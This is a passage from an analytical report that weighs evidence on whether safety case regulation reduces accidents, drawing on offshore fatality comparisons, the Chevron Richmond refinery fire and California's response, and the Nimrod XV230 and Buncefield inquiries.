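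The staff argue that a regulator under a safety case regime could have made BP move the trailers, since moving them was easy. The regulator would have had that power, but it would have had to know about the trailers and object to them. BP's policy treated such trailers as posing little or no danger, in line with guidance from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. A British inspector who accepted the API's guidance as good practice might have accepted the trailers too.

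### Macondo and the presidential commission

In April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled. President Obama appointed a national commission, which recommended an independent safety organisation for the industry that would not lobby, according to the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations requires collective action*.

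The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, also wanted the government to consider safety cases. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports a March 2011 speech in which he said deepwater drilling could benefit from the North Sea approach. He expected the change to be easier than in Britain, where it had taken nearly a decade, because many companies in the Gulf already worked under the North Sea rules. He also asked the industry to support $358 million in extra funding to strengthen the regulator's staff.

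The API approved its own Center for Offshore Safety later that month. Years later, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still recommending that the centre become independent of the API. The government did not introduce a safety case regime, so the Gulf could still be compared with places that require safety cases.

### The fivefold difference in death rates

Reilly told his audience that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's. The figure comes from a chart in the commission's report, which Oil & Gas Journal describes. The chart used three sets of data, all expressed as deaths per 100 million hours worked:

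| Compiler | Years | Comparison | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Association of Drilling Contractors | 2004–09 | United States and Europe | 5 |
| International Association of Oil & Gas Producers | 2004–09 | North America and Europe | nearly 4 |
| International Regulators' Forum | 2007–09 | United States and Europe | 8 |

All three sets of figures show a difference in the same direction, so it is unlikely to be purely an error in one organisation's records. But they measure worker deaths in general. The periods covered begin long after Piper Alpha and end before Macondo, so the figures exclude the accidents that started the debate.

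Transport accidents killed 65 of the 128 workers who died in American offshore oil and gas operations from 2003 to 2010, including 49 in helicopter crashes. Fires and explosions killed 17, presumably including the 11 at Macondo. *Oil & Gas Journal* points out that installations in the Gulf are smaller and more numerous than in the North Sea, and that workers transfer between them many times more often. Gulf workers are therefore more exposed to transport accidents, regardless of how platform safety is regulated.

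Transport alone probably does not explain the whole difference. Suppose the drilling contractors' data contained transport deaths in the same proportion. Removing all of them from the American figure, and none from the European one, would leave a ratio of

5 × (128 − 65) ÷ 128 ≈ 2.5.

Even on this generous assumption, the American death rate would be about two and a half times as high. Offshore work in Europe may really have been safer day to day, but training, staffing, equipment and platform size could all have contributed.

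The American records also have problems. Companies' reports of hours worked were apparently inconsistent or incomplete before 2010, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), and missing hours would make the death rate look too high. Southerly's *Offshore oil and gas worker fatalities are underreported by federal safety agency* (2021) reported that the offshore regulator undercounted deaths, which would make the rate look too low. The total depends heavily on which deaths are included. The 128 deaths above average 16 a year, while the regulator's table shows 4 for 2009 and 12 for 2010.

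### Disasters and near-disasters

The American system looks far safer if the comparison counts deaths in disasters instead. Among the accidents the National Academies list, the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland in 1980 and the destruction of Piper Alpha in 1988 killed 290 people in the North Sea. The two American accidents on the list, a platform fire in 1989 and Macondo, killed 18. However, both North Sea disasters happened before the reforms they prompted.

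Since those reforms, the list contains one disaster in the Gulf, Macondo, and none in the North Sea. This difference is weak evidence, because if the two regions had equal risk and did equal amounts of work, a single disaster would still have a 50% chance of happening in the Gulf. The list also includes the 2009 Montara blowout off Australia, where offshore facilities had needed safety cases since the 1990s. Montara is weak evidence too, but if Macondo counts against the American system, Montara should count against safety-case systems.

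Blowouts that stop short of disaster are more common. Oil & Gas Journal's *Evaluating Offshore Drilling Risks* found that they decreased in the Gulf between 2008 and 2012 but increased in Britain. This is weak evidence against safety cases, because the Gulf decrease depends heavily on the starting year. The regulator's counts of lost well control, which the National Academies reproduce, were 3, 2, 5 and 4 from 2009 to 2012, then 9 in 2013. The British increase could also mean that crews had become better at recognising and reporting blowouts.

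Later American figures show how much such counts can change without a safety case law. Losses of well control fell from nine in 2013 to none in 2017, then rose to four in 2021. Deaths stayed at about one a year from 2014 to 2018, then rose to six in both 2019 and 2020. If the United States had introduced safety cases in 2013, supporters could have cited the record of the next five years as proof that they worked.

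Maintenance also varied from company to company, as it did under the British regime. Operators reporting to the Center for Offshore Safety completed an average of 89.2% of their planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing on time in 2021, but individual companies ranged from 72.4% to 100%. The companies reported these figures themselves, and nobody has compiled figures in the same form for the North Sea, so they cannot show which system leads to better maintenance.

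### Norway does not require an accepted safety case

The European regimes in these comparisons differ from one another more than the debate suggests. In Norway, an operator does not have to submit a safety case for acceptance, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's staff. The regulator expects companies to prepare the equivalent documents and can ask to see them during an audit. Norwegian law also requires companies to reduce risk as far as possible unless the cost is significantly disproportionate, which is close to ALARP. Reilly's supporters and the trade press often count Norway as a safety case country, and Offshore Engineer dates the method there to the late 1970s.

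The commission noted that Norway's regulator still "consents" to an activity before work begins, and only once the operator has demonstrated that it has adequate systems for managing safety and risk. Norway therefore lacks a safety case regime in the strict sense, but like such regimes, it requires companies to justify their own approach.

This weakens European averages as evidence for safety cases. The Board's staff cite falling leaks in both Norway and Britain as support for the safety case approach. If both countries improved, the cause may be something they share, such as a general duty to reduce risk or a well-staffed regulator, and formal acceptance of a document may add little. A careful comparison of British and Norwegian platforms would test that directly. It would have fewer confounding differences than a comparison with the Gulf, because the two countries operate in the same sea,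 with similar weather and many of the same companies.

### Leveson, Wilkinson and Steinzor

Critics of safety cases have used accident rates just as loosely. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil and gas, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support the claim.

It is unclear from Wilkinson's quotation which industry Leveson used as the comparison. If she meant the American offshore industry, her claim is inconsistent with all three of the commission's datasets, at least on worker deaths. If she meant other industries, such as the American nuclear submarines she also discusses, the difference may only reflect how dangerous offshore work is. Neither reading supports the idea that safety cases cause accidents.

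Wilkinson's data do not establish the opposite. The British statistics he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, and include no comparison with another country. He also argues that injury rates cannot settle the question because they do not track the risk of fires and explosions. The National Academies agree that injury trends do not indicate the risk of disaster. This objection applies equally to Reilly's fivefold figure and Leveson's claim. Wilkinson regulated North Sea platforms for HSE and helped design Australia's offshore regulator, so he knows the subject firsthand but is not neutral.

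The legal scholar Rena Steinzor (2011) made a different case against importing the British system in *Lessons from the North Sea*. She objected that British safety cases are confidential. Company officials and regulators can read the whole document, but workers' representatives can do so only in limited circumstances. She also argued that the British system tolerates a level of risk that conflicts with American law, and that American regulators lacked the resources to make safety cases even minimally successful.

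Confidentiality looks like the easiest of these problems to fix. Shell has published a summary of the safety case for its Geelong refinery in Australia, though outsiders can do little to check the argument from a summary. A supporter of safety cases could answer the objection about tolerated risk by arguing that American refinery rules set no limit at all, and that stating a limit does not increase the risk. But a public agency that formally accepts a stated chance of workers dying may face legal and political objections that it avoids by not stating one.

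The shortage of resources is the most serious objection, because inspectors who cannot challenge a company's engineers may officially endorse a weak argument. Reilly's call for more funding suggests he saw the same problem, but he thought the government could solve it.

### Refinery losses and the Swiss Re figure

The debate over safety cases moved from offshore drilling to refineries after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. Supporters of reform often cited a finding by the reinsurance company Swiss Re that American refineries suffered three times the financial losses of refineries in the "EU cluster". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's staff took the figure from occupational health specialist Michael Wilson's 2013 report to California's governor. Wilson cited an extract from a draft Swiss Re technical report of June 2006.

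Despite its name, the "EU cluster" includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states and Egypt as well as all of Europe. These countries have many different regulatory systems, so a threefold difference between this group and the United States cannot be attributed to European law, let alone to safety cases.

The Board's staff repeat the figure without giving the years it covers or its denominator, so a reader cannot tell whether Swiss Re adjusted for the number or size of refineries. Financial losses probably reflect major fires and explosions better than injury rates do, since injury rates also count accidents that destroy no equipment, such as a worker's fall from a ladder. But the same fire costs more at a larger or more modern plant. One very expensive accident can also account for most of the losses over several years, and the Texas City explosion happened only 15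 months before the draft's date.

The staff's draft cites accident counts from the Environmental Protection Agency, which recorded 234 accidents at refineries between 2000 and 2010. This was more than in any other industry the agency covered, although refineries made up only about 1% of some 13,000 facilities. The much larger chemical manufacturing sector had 218. The counts show that refineries had a serious problem, but not that the regulations caused it, because the chemical plants were subject to the same federal programme.

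### The Chevron Richmond fire

The fire began when a 52-inch length of steel pipe, thinned by corrosion, ruptured and released a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour. The cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped without serious injury. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

Over the previous ten years, Chevron's specialists had repeatedly recommended inspecting every component of the vulnerable piping, and some had proposed replacing it with a more resistant metal. Managers did not carry out the full inspections, and in 2006 they limited the replacement to a small section that excluded the part that later failed. The company's metallurgists did not take part in its 2009 hazard analysis, which did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak. The analysis listed effective maintenance and inspection among the safeguards, but nobody checked whether they were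 effective.

A safety case might have helped here, because an outside reviewer could have asked for proof that the inspections had taken place. But Chevron could also have copied the same unsupported statement about maintenance into a safety case. In its North Sea inspections, HSE had already found many poorly maintained platforms whose safety cases it had accepted. Much would have depended on the reviewer, and the Board's staff found that California's regulatory agencies lacked the necessary technical staff and that their employees earned much less than the refinery personnel they dealt with.

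The staff nevertheless drafted a proposal for a full safety case regime, in which highly trained inspectors would review and enforce each company's report (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*). The Board's three voting members considered the draft at a public meeting in Richmond on 15 January 2014. Rogers (2014) reported in *Richmond* that only the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, voted to adopt it.

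Beth Rosenberg thought a safety case regime might be both insufficient and unnecessarily complex, and that refineries needed more immediate remedies. Mark Griffon wanted more study and more attention to the powers that state and county regulators already had. Doubts also came from labour as well as industry. The API warned of added complexity without guaranteed benefits, and some labour representatives feared that the proposal would draw effort away from practical changes such as higher fines and faster appeals. Local environmental groups and Richmond's mayor supported it. The two members who voted against adoption left open the possibility of supporting a revised version.

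### What the Board finally asked for

The revised staff draft of May 2014 still recommended a system based on "safety case" principles. In November the U.S. Chemical Safety Board unanimously approved a final report, but accounts of it conflict. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* said the report repeated the call for a safety case regime. The Board's announcement, *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), does not use the term.

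The wording of the main recommendation resolves most of the conflict. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* reproduces it in full, and it asks California to "enhance and restructure" its existing regulations, again without mentioning safety cases. Many of the same elements remain:

- Each refinery would write a comprehensive hazard analysis, explain why its safeguards would be effective, and aim to reduce risks to ALARP "or similar".
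- Technically competent regulators would review the analysis thoroughly and inspect the refinery to see that it was following it.
- Workers would elect safety representatives and have the authority to stop work they considered unsafe.
- The public would receive a summary, and the regulator would have a secure source of funding.

The recommendation does not make the regulator's acceptance a condition of operating, so the Board's formal request stopped short of a safety case regime. *Oil & Gas Journal* was right, though, that the Board still wanted much of what such a regime contains.

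### California's 2017 rule

California's new refinery regulation took effect on 1 October 2017. Refineries must review how corrosion and other processes could damage their equipment, which addresses the direct cause of the Richmond fire. They must also analyse whether their safeguards are effective, prefer measures that remove a hazard to those that only contain it, and study human factors such as fatigue and staffing. Thompson reported in *Despite CSB Vote, Parts of ‘Safety Case’ Will be in State Refinery Reforms* that state officials saw parts of the safety case system in these plans.

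The rule omits the outside review that the Board had requested. Refineries do not have to send their hazard analyses to the regulator, which can request them but does not have to examine them. Companies audit their own compliance every three years. In July 2021 the Board accepted this arrangement as an adequate alternative and closed the recommendation. In this respect California is closer to Norway, where the company keeps the documents and the regulator can request them, than to Britain. Unlike Norway, California does not require consent before an activity begins.

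The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *California Refinery Safety* describes the state's actions as a model for the rest of the country, but the Board has not shown that they reduced accidents. In its 2021 decision, the Board compared the text of the regulation with that of the recommendation and gave no incident counts. In March 2026, it closed a related recommendation on safety indicators, citing revised audit checklists and reporting forms but again no results (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

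There should be enough incidents to study. The Board counted 17 significant ones at California refineries in 2012, although its definition included events that merely attracted heavy media attention. At that rate, about three years of data from before the rule and three from after it would be enough to detect a halving in incidents. The same calculation gives centuries for disasters. Refineries must publish a form with their safety indicators by 30 June each year, and refineries in other states can serve as a comparison group if they still follow the older federal standard. Such a study would test California's stricter duties on companies, but not acceptance by a regulator, which California never introduced.

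## Nimrod and Buncefield: inquiries that blamed the safety documents

Accident inquiries give a much closer view of what a particular safety case did than national accident rates do. After a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005 and an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, investigators traced who had written the safety documents, who had read them and how well they matched the facts. They found serious faults in both sets of documents and in how companies and officials had handled them.

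### The fire aboard the Nimrod

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker in mid-air. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board.

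The crew could not have put the fire out, because it began in a part of the lower fuselage that was out of their reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel had collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay and ignited on a duct carrying hot air.

Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the independent review that the government ordered in December 2007. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary, which traces the hazard to three design decisions over 20 years:

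- In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. As JPT's *Risk management* explains, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, where fuel could pool.
- In about 1979 British Aerospace added a conditioning pack with its own hot duct. The fuel most probably ignited there.
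- In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. An overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel.

### How the safety case was made

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. XV230 had entered service in 1969, so the safety case was written for a design more than 30 years old.

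BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took no part and that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

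The executive summary shows where the process went wrong. BAE Systems had listed the danger of a fire at the duct as Hazard H73, so somebody had thought of it. The failure came in four later steps:

1. BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly. It left the hazard "Open", with the work unfinished, and "Unclassified", with no risk category. Across the whole list it left 40% of hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work.
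2. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
3. The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ's staff also signed it off, without having read any of them.
4. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and put H73 in the category "Tolerable".

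The fourth step removed the last chance of catching the hazard, because nobody had a reason to spend money on a risk already rated tolerable. The forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* quotes a BBC report on the inquest, where the project team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, said that the hazard assessment had contained a mistake. The assessors had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", and he accepted that they should have graded it higher.

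The Nimrod safety case is the clearest recorded example of a safety case creating false confidence. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought the underlying cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The document reinforced that assumption. Before the handover, a careful official might have wondered whether anyone had checked the aircraft for fire risks, but afterwards the project team had signed reports that appeared to answer the question.

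### Twelve faults and a new name

The government had also asked Haddon-Cave to examine how the military compiled safety cases in general. According to Aerossurance, he found a dozen shortcomings and said they affected "a significant proportion" of the Ministry's safety cases.

Many of the documents were too long and hard to understand, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely hired consultants, who charged fees out of proportion to the risks and might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft contributed little or nothing. For older aircraft, the writers retrieved decades-old design paperwork and ignored the effects of age. They wrote mainly to comply with the regulations, and set out to argue that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be.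 Auditors checked the procedure but not the content, and the finished documents then sat unused.

Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but changing how the military used them. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the documents themselves, with a major role for the people who operated and maintained the aircraft. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to read and in proportion to the risk. He also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety.

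The government did not adopt the name "Risk Case". The current military manual, the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls the documents safety cases, though it has a chapter on their common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod Review. Keeping the old name probably did little harm, since consultants could have written a "Risk Case" with just as little substance. Creating the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 was a more substantial reform, because it gave military aviation a dedicated regulator.

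Haddon-Cave recommended that each aircraft have a single Risk Case owned by the regulator, which could have compromised independent review. If the regulator helps to write the document, someone else has to review it. Ownership by the regulator also fits poorly with the Robens principle that those who create a risk should control it.

Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

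### Would a competent safety case have saved the aircraft?

Haddon-Cave's most important finding for this question favours safety cases. He concluded that if the Nimrod safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention, the fire risks would have been identified and dealt with, and the loss of XV230 "would have been avoided". In his speech eight years later, he still called safety cases "invaluable".

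The finding is more specific than the opinions of managers and regulators that make up much of the offshore evidence. It identifies the hazard, who mishandled it and at what stage. The first step of the reasoning is also convincing. Haddon-Cave said the pipes were at 400 degrees and ran where fuel could reach them at any time. A competent assessor would not have needed to predict an overflow during refuelling to see the hazard, because the hot duct was dangerous wherever the fuel came from.

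But the loss would have been avoided only if four other things had also gone right. The assessors had to rate the hazard as intolerable, and officials had to accept that rating. Officials then had to fund a modification or restrict how crews used the duct before September 2006, about 18 months after the safety case was complete. Finally, the remedy had to work. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, a competent safety case would have had only about a 41% chance of saving the aircraft (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows that a competent safety case could well have failed to prevent the loss even if each step was likely to succeed.

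An earlier incident is evidence that the later steps were doubtful. In November 2004 the conditioning pack's hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", yet XV230 was still flying with the same hazard nearly two years later. If a burst duct did not persuade officials to remove the danger, a well-argued document might not have done so either. A supporter of safety cases could reply that officials would have learned from a competent one what the burst duct meant, and that the Nimrod's safety case was still unfinished when the duct burst.

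During the years of the safety case, the Ministry was reorganising and aiming to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20%. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, which reproduces a chapter of the review, lists other omissions in this period: nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures. Either task, or a simple inspection of the bay for places where fuel could reach a hot surface, might have exposed the hazard without a safety case.

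Haddon-Cave made a similar finding about procurement. He thought XV230 would probably no longer have been flying in September 2006 if the Nimrod's replacement had not been delayed. Prompt procurement would therefore probably have saved the crew too, but this does not show that prompt procurement is an effective way to prevent fires. The review shows that a competent safety case was one of several things that could have prevented this accident, but not how often safety cases are competent or how often competent ones prevent accidents.

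### Hopkins and the missing regulator

Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, drew a different lesson from the Nimrod. In *Explaining “Safety Case”* (2012), he argued that a safety case regime will almost certainly fail without a competent regulator to scrutinise the documents. He considers a competent and independent regulator one of the five basic features of such a regime. No external regulator had examined the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry approved it internally, at what it called a "customer acceptance conference".

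The facts support him up to a point. The Ministry paid for the safety case, wrote part of it, approved it and needed the aircraft for operations. A regulator with the power to withhold approval would have had less reason to accept a list with 40% of its hazards still open, and could have noticed the open hazards without special knowledge of Nimrods. In the North Sea, where HSE reviewed safety cases from outside, its assessors raised hundreds of issues and secured some changes to equipment.

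However, the Nimrod did nominally have an independent reviewer. This was QinetiQ, a separate company, whose staff approved reports they had not read. Independence alone was therefore not enough, and Hopkins's condition has to include competence, time and the authority to refuse approval. He does stress that a good regulator needs highly educated staff and much higher salaries than regulators usually pay.

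This reply defends the safety case regime but concedes that the document does little by itself. If a safety case works only when expert inspectors challenge it, part of the credit for any improvement belongs to the inspectors. Such inspectors might have found the Nimrod's duct from its drawings and maintenance records alone. A safety case could still make their work faster by giving them a list of claims to check. Hazard H73 was on such a list in the Nimrod's report, marked as unfinished. A comparison would have to measure how much the document adds to the work of a good regulator, and the Nimrod can't provide that comparison because it had no such regulator.

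The reasoning also becomes circular if people decide after every accident that the regulator must have been incompetent, because then no accident can count against safety cases. To avoid this, supporters would have to define a competent regulator in advance, for example by the number of specialists per site or the share of claims that inspectors verify in person. Buncefield is a useful second example because the depot did have an outside regulator, with legal powers and a copy of the operator's safety report.

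### The explosion at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005 a pipeline was delivering petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil storage depot. The regulator's own account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, explains how both of the tank's safeguards failed. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, and the Authority consists of HSE and the Environment Agency.)

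At 3:05 a.m. the gauge that measured the fuel level stuck, so the control room's alarms did not sound as the tank went on filling. A separate high-level switch should then have shut off the flow, but it did not work. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The maintenance contractor's staff had not fitted the padlock, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. By the time the vapour exploded at about 6 o'clock, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

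The tank belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron. HOSL's site held enough fuel to count as "top-tier" under the COMAH Regulations, the British version of a European directive on major accidents. HOSL therefore had to write a safety report showing how it controlled the site's hazards.

### What investigators found in the safety report

A contractor wrote HOSL's safety report, and the company's board never scrutinised it. The board met only twice a year. HOSL had no employees, and Total's staff ran the depot. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), a set of workshop notes published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that Total had not reviewed the report either.

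The COMAH Competent Authority compared the report with the site and found that parts of it were "aspirational". The clearest discrepancies were these:

| What HOSL stated or required in the safety report | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments had guided a critical review of the list of safety-critical parts. | Staff had compiled the list without any fundamental rationale. |
| Staff would carry out a "management of change" review before replacing critical equipment. | Nobody considered one when the high-level switch on Tank 912 was replaced in 2004. |
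| The site complied with industry codes. | The joints in several bunds, the walled enclosures that catch spills, were neither watertight nor fire-resistant, as the codes required. |

The second discrepancy is the most relevant to the explosion, because a proper review of the new switch might have revealed what the padlock was for. The operator had written down this sensible precaution but did not take it. The Authority made the same point about Total's internal safety manual, which was separate from the safety report. It said the accident "may well" not have happened if staff had used the manual's systems.

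The gauge's failures show how far the paperwork had diverged from the daily running of the depot. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but staff did not record this in the defects log and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. A safety report written in 2003 could not have mentioned a fault that began in 2005, but a manager who used the report as a working document might have asked for regular figures on the reliability of the tank's two safeguards.

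The bunds are the most direct link between the report and the harm. According to the Authority, HOSL would have found the defective joints if it had reviewed the detailed design of the bunds while preparing the report. The joints let fuel and firefighting foam escape from the site and pollute the groundwater. They did not cause the explosion, so a better report would more plausibly have reduced the pollution than prevented the blast.

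### The regulator's unfinished assessment

HOSL's site became top-tier only in July 2002, when the Regulations changed, and its safety report was due by July 2003. When the depot exploded about 29 months after that deadline, the regulator had not finished assessing the report. An early progress report in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident* (2008) records that the regulator had finished its assessments for the two neighbouring sites, run by the British Pipeline Agency (BPA) and BP.

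The law allowed the depot to keep operating in the meantime. The regulator had to examine each report and tell the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time. It could prohibit operations where safety measures were seriously deficient, but operators did not need to have their reports accepted before operating, so this was not a full safety case regime by the definition used for offshore platforms. Participants in the JRC workshop asked whether the delay was due to demanding approval standards, too few staff or other priorities, but did not reach an answer.

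BPA's bund around its Tank 12, built in 2002, also lacked the seals that keep joints watertight, and it leaked extensively during the fire. The original specification had called for a structure that would retain liquid. The regulator had completed its assessment of BPA's safety report, but this had not led anyone to correct the fault before the accident. That is some evidence against the suggestion in Hopkins's argument that a finished assessment would have helped. An assessor at a desk would be unlikely to discover that seals were missing inside a concrete wall or that a tank lacked a padlock. Finding such faults requires an inspector to check the document's claims on site, as Hopkins also recommends.

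Independent auditors had also examined the site. The COMAH Competent Authority found that they checked whether management systems were in place, but not whether anybody was using them. Haddon-Cave found almost exactly the same problem in audits of military safety cases.

The criminal proceedings ended in July 2010 with five companies convicted. They had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*. By then a joint task group from the regulator and the industry had developed stronger common standards for storing and transferring fuel. The UK government's *The Buncefield Investigation* said the regulator would assess any resulting changes to top-tier safety reports, so the reports remained part of the system. But the main remedy for overfilled tanks was shared standards for every large petrol depot, much as a specific rule on shutdown valves had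 followed Piper Alpha.

### Sites that need not write a report

"Lower-tier" sites, which hold enough dangerous substances to come under the COMAH Regulations but too little to need a safety report, are a possible comparison group for top-tier sites. Comparing the two tiers' accident rates would address the effect of safety reports more directly than any inquiry, but the regulator's report on Buncefield gives neither rate.

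Simply comparing accident counts at top-tier and lower-tier sites would probably make safety reports look worse than they are, because top-tier sites tend to be larger. Suppose a top-tier depot has 20 tanks, a lower-tier depot has 5, and every tank is equally likely to overflow. The larger depot would have four times as many overflows on average. If writing a safety report halved the risk for each of its tanks, it would still have twice as many, which could be mistaken for evidence that safety reports increase risk. Researchers would have to adjust for size or study only sites close to the top-tier threshold.

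Top-tier sites must also prepare emergency plans for the site, and local authorities must prepare plans for the surrounding area. Any difference between the tiers would partly reflect these plans. Counting overflows and leaks instead of injuries would reduce this problem, since an emergency plan can limit the harm from an overflow but does not prevent one.

The change in the Regulations in July 2002 would allow a better study. It moved two of the three Buncefield sites, and presumably many sites elsewhere, into the top tier because the law had changed, not because the sites had become more or less dangerous. Researchers could compare leaks at the reclassified sites, before and after the change, with leaks over the same years at similar sites that stayed in the lower tier. The Buncefield explosion would count as one accident at a reclassified site. The study could also check whether results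 differed once the regulator had finished its assessment.

### Why inquiries cannot measure effectiveness

An inquiry begins after an accident. Investigators can establish whether the safety case for the system involved was good or hollow, but they seldom examine the safety cases of systems that had no accident. Without that comparison, they cannot tell whether hollow safety cases make accidents more likely.

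Imagine an industry with 1,000 hazardous systems, each with a safety case, and ten accidents over a decade. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Accident | No accident | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good safety case | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Hollow safety case | 9 | 891 | 1% |

The accident rate is 1% in both rows, but inquiries would fill only the "Accident" column. They would find hollow safety cases in nine out of ten accidents because nine out of ten safety cases in the industry are hollow. From those findings, newspapers would reasonably report that bad safety cases were to blame.

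Now keep the same ten accidents and change only the column that nobody has examined. If *G* is the number of systems with good safety cases and *H* the number with hollow ones, then

(accident rate with a hollow case) ÷ (accident rate with a good case) = (9 ÷ *H*) ÷ (1 ÷ *G*) = 9 × *G* ÷ *H*.

With 500 systems of each kind, those with hollow safety cases would have accidents nine times as often as those with good ones, so good safety cases would be extremely valuable. With 50 good and 950 hollow, the ratio would be about 0.5, meaning that systems with good safety cases would have accidents about twice as often. The findings of the ten inquiries would be the same in all three industries.

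This affects how much the Nimrod should change anyone's mind. Haddon-Cave believed that serious faults were common in military safety cases. Suppose 80% of them were hollow. If quality made no difference to safety, there would be an 80% chance that the next aircraft to crash had a hollow safety case. If a hollow safety case made a crash nine times as likely, the chance would be

(0.8 × 9) ÷ (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 97%.

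The two chances are so close that finding a hollow safety case after one crash barely helps to decide between them. The more common the faults were, the less we can infer from finding them after the loss of XV230. Haddon-Cave's conclusion rests on the physical details: the duct, the fuel and the mistaken rating of H73. Those details explain this accident well, but they do not provide an accident rate.

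Hindsight makes the problem worse. An investigator who knows where a fire started will look first at that part of the safety case, and any weakness there will seem obvious. The officials who handled the Nimrod's hazard list in 2004 did not know that H73 would be the one to kill people. But some of Haddon-Cave's evidence does not depend on hindsight. Anyone could have counted the open and unclassified hazards before the crash, and QinetiQ's staff knew at the time that they had not read the reports.

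Inquiries are held after accidents, so they also miss the cases where a safety case prevented one. One offshore operator replaced six mooring lines after HSE asked questions while reviewing its safety case. If those lines would otherwise have failed in a storm, the review may have saved the crew, but there would have been no accident to prompt an inquiry.

After Buncefield, teams led by HSE briefly checked 108 similar fuel depots that had not had an accident. JOIFF's *Checks show fuel storage 'faults'* reports good compliance at most of them and significant issues at five. Buncefield may have been unusually badly run, or the checks may have been too shallow, since auditors had visited HOSL before the explosion without ending its worst problems. The inspectors checked the condition of the depots and not the quality of their safety reports, so the results don't show whether sites without accidents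 had better reports.

Researchers could fill it without reading all 1,000 safety cases. Medical researchers face a similar problem with rare diseases, and compare patients with a sample of healthy people. Safety researchers could take a random sample of safety cases from systems without accidents and mix in those from systems that had one. They would use only versions written before any accident, remove anything that revealed the outcome, and ask independent engineers to grade them all. They could then estimate *G* ÷ *H*, the only unknown in the formula. With ten accidents the estimate would still be rough, but researchers could make it more precise by studying systems that had serious leaks or fires, which are much more common than disasters.

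## British railways: safety cases adopted in 1994 and dropped in 2006

Britain's railways adopted safety cases in 1994 and dropped them in 2006, so researchers can look for a change in the accident rate at each date. They can also compare later accident rates with the earlier trend, because fatal train accidents are well documented for decades before 1994.

### What the government switched on and off

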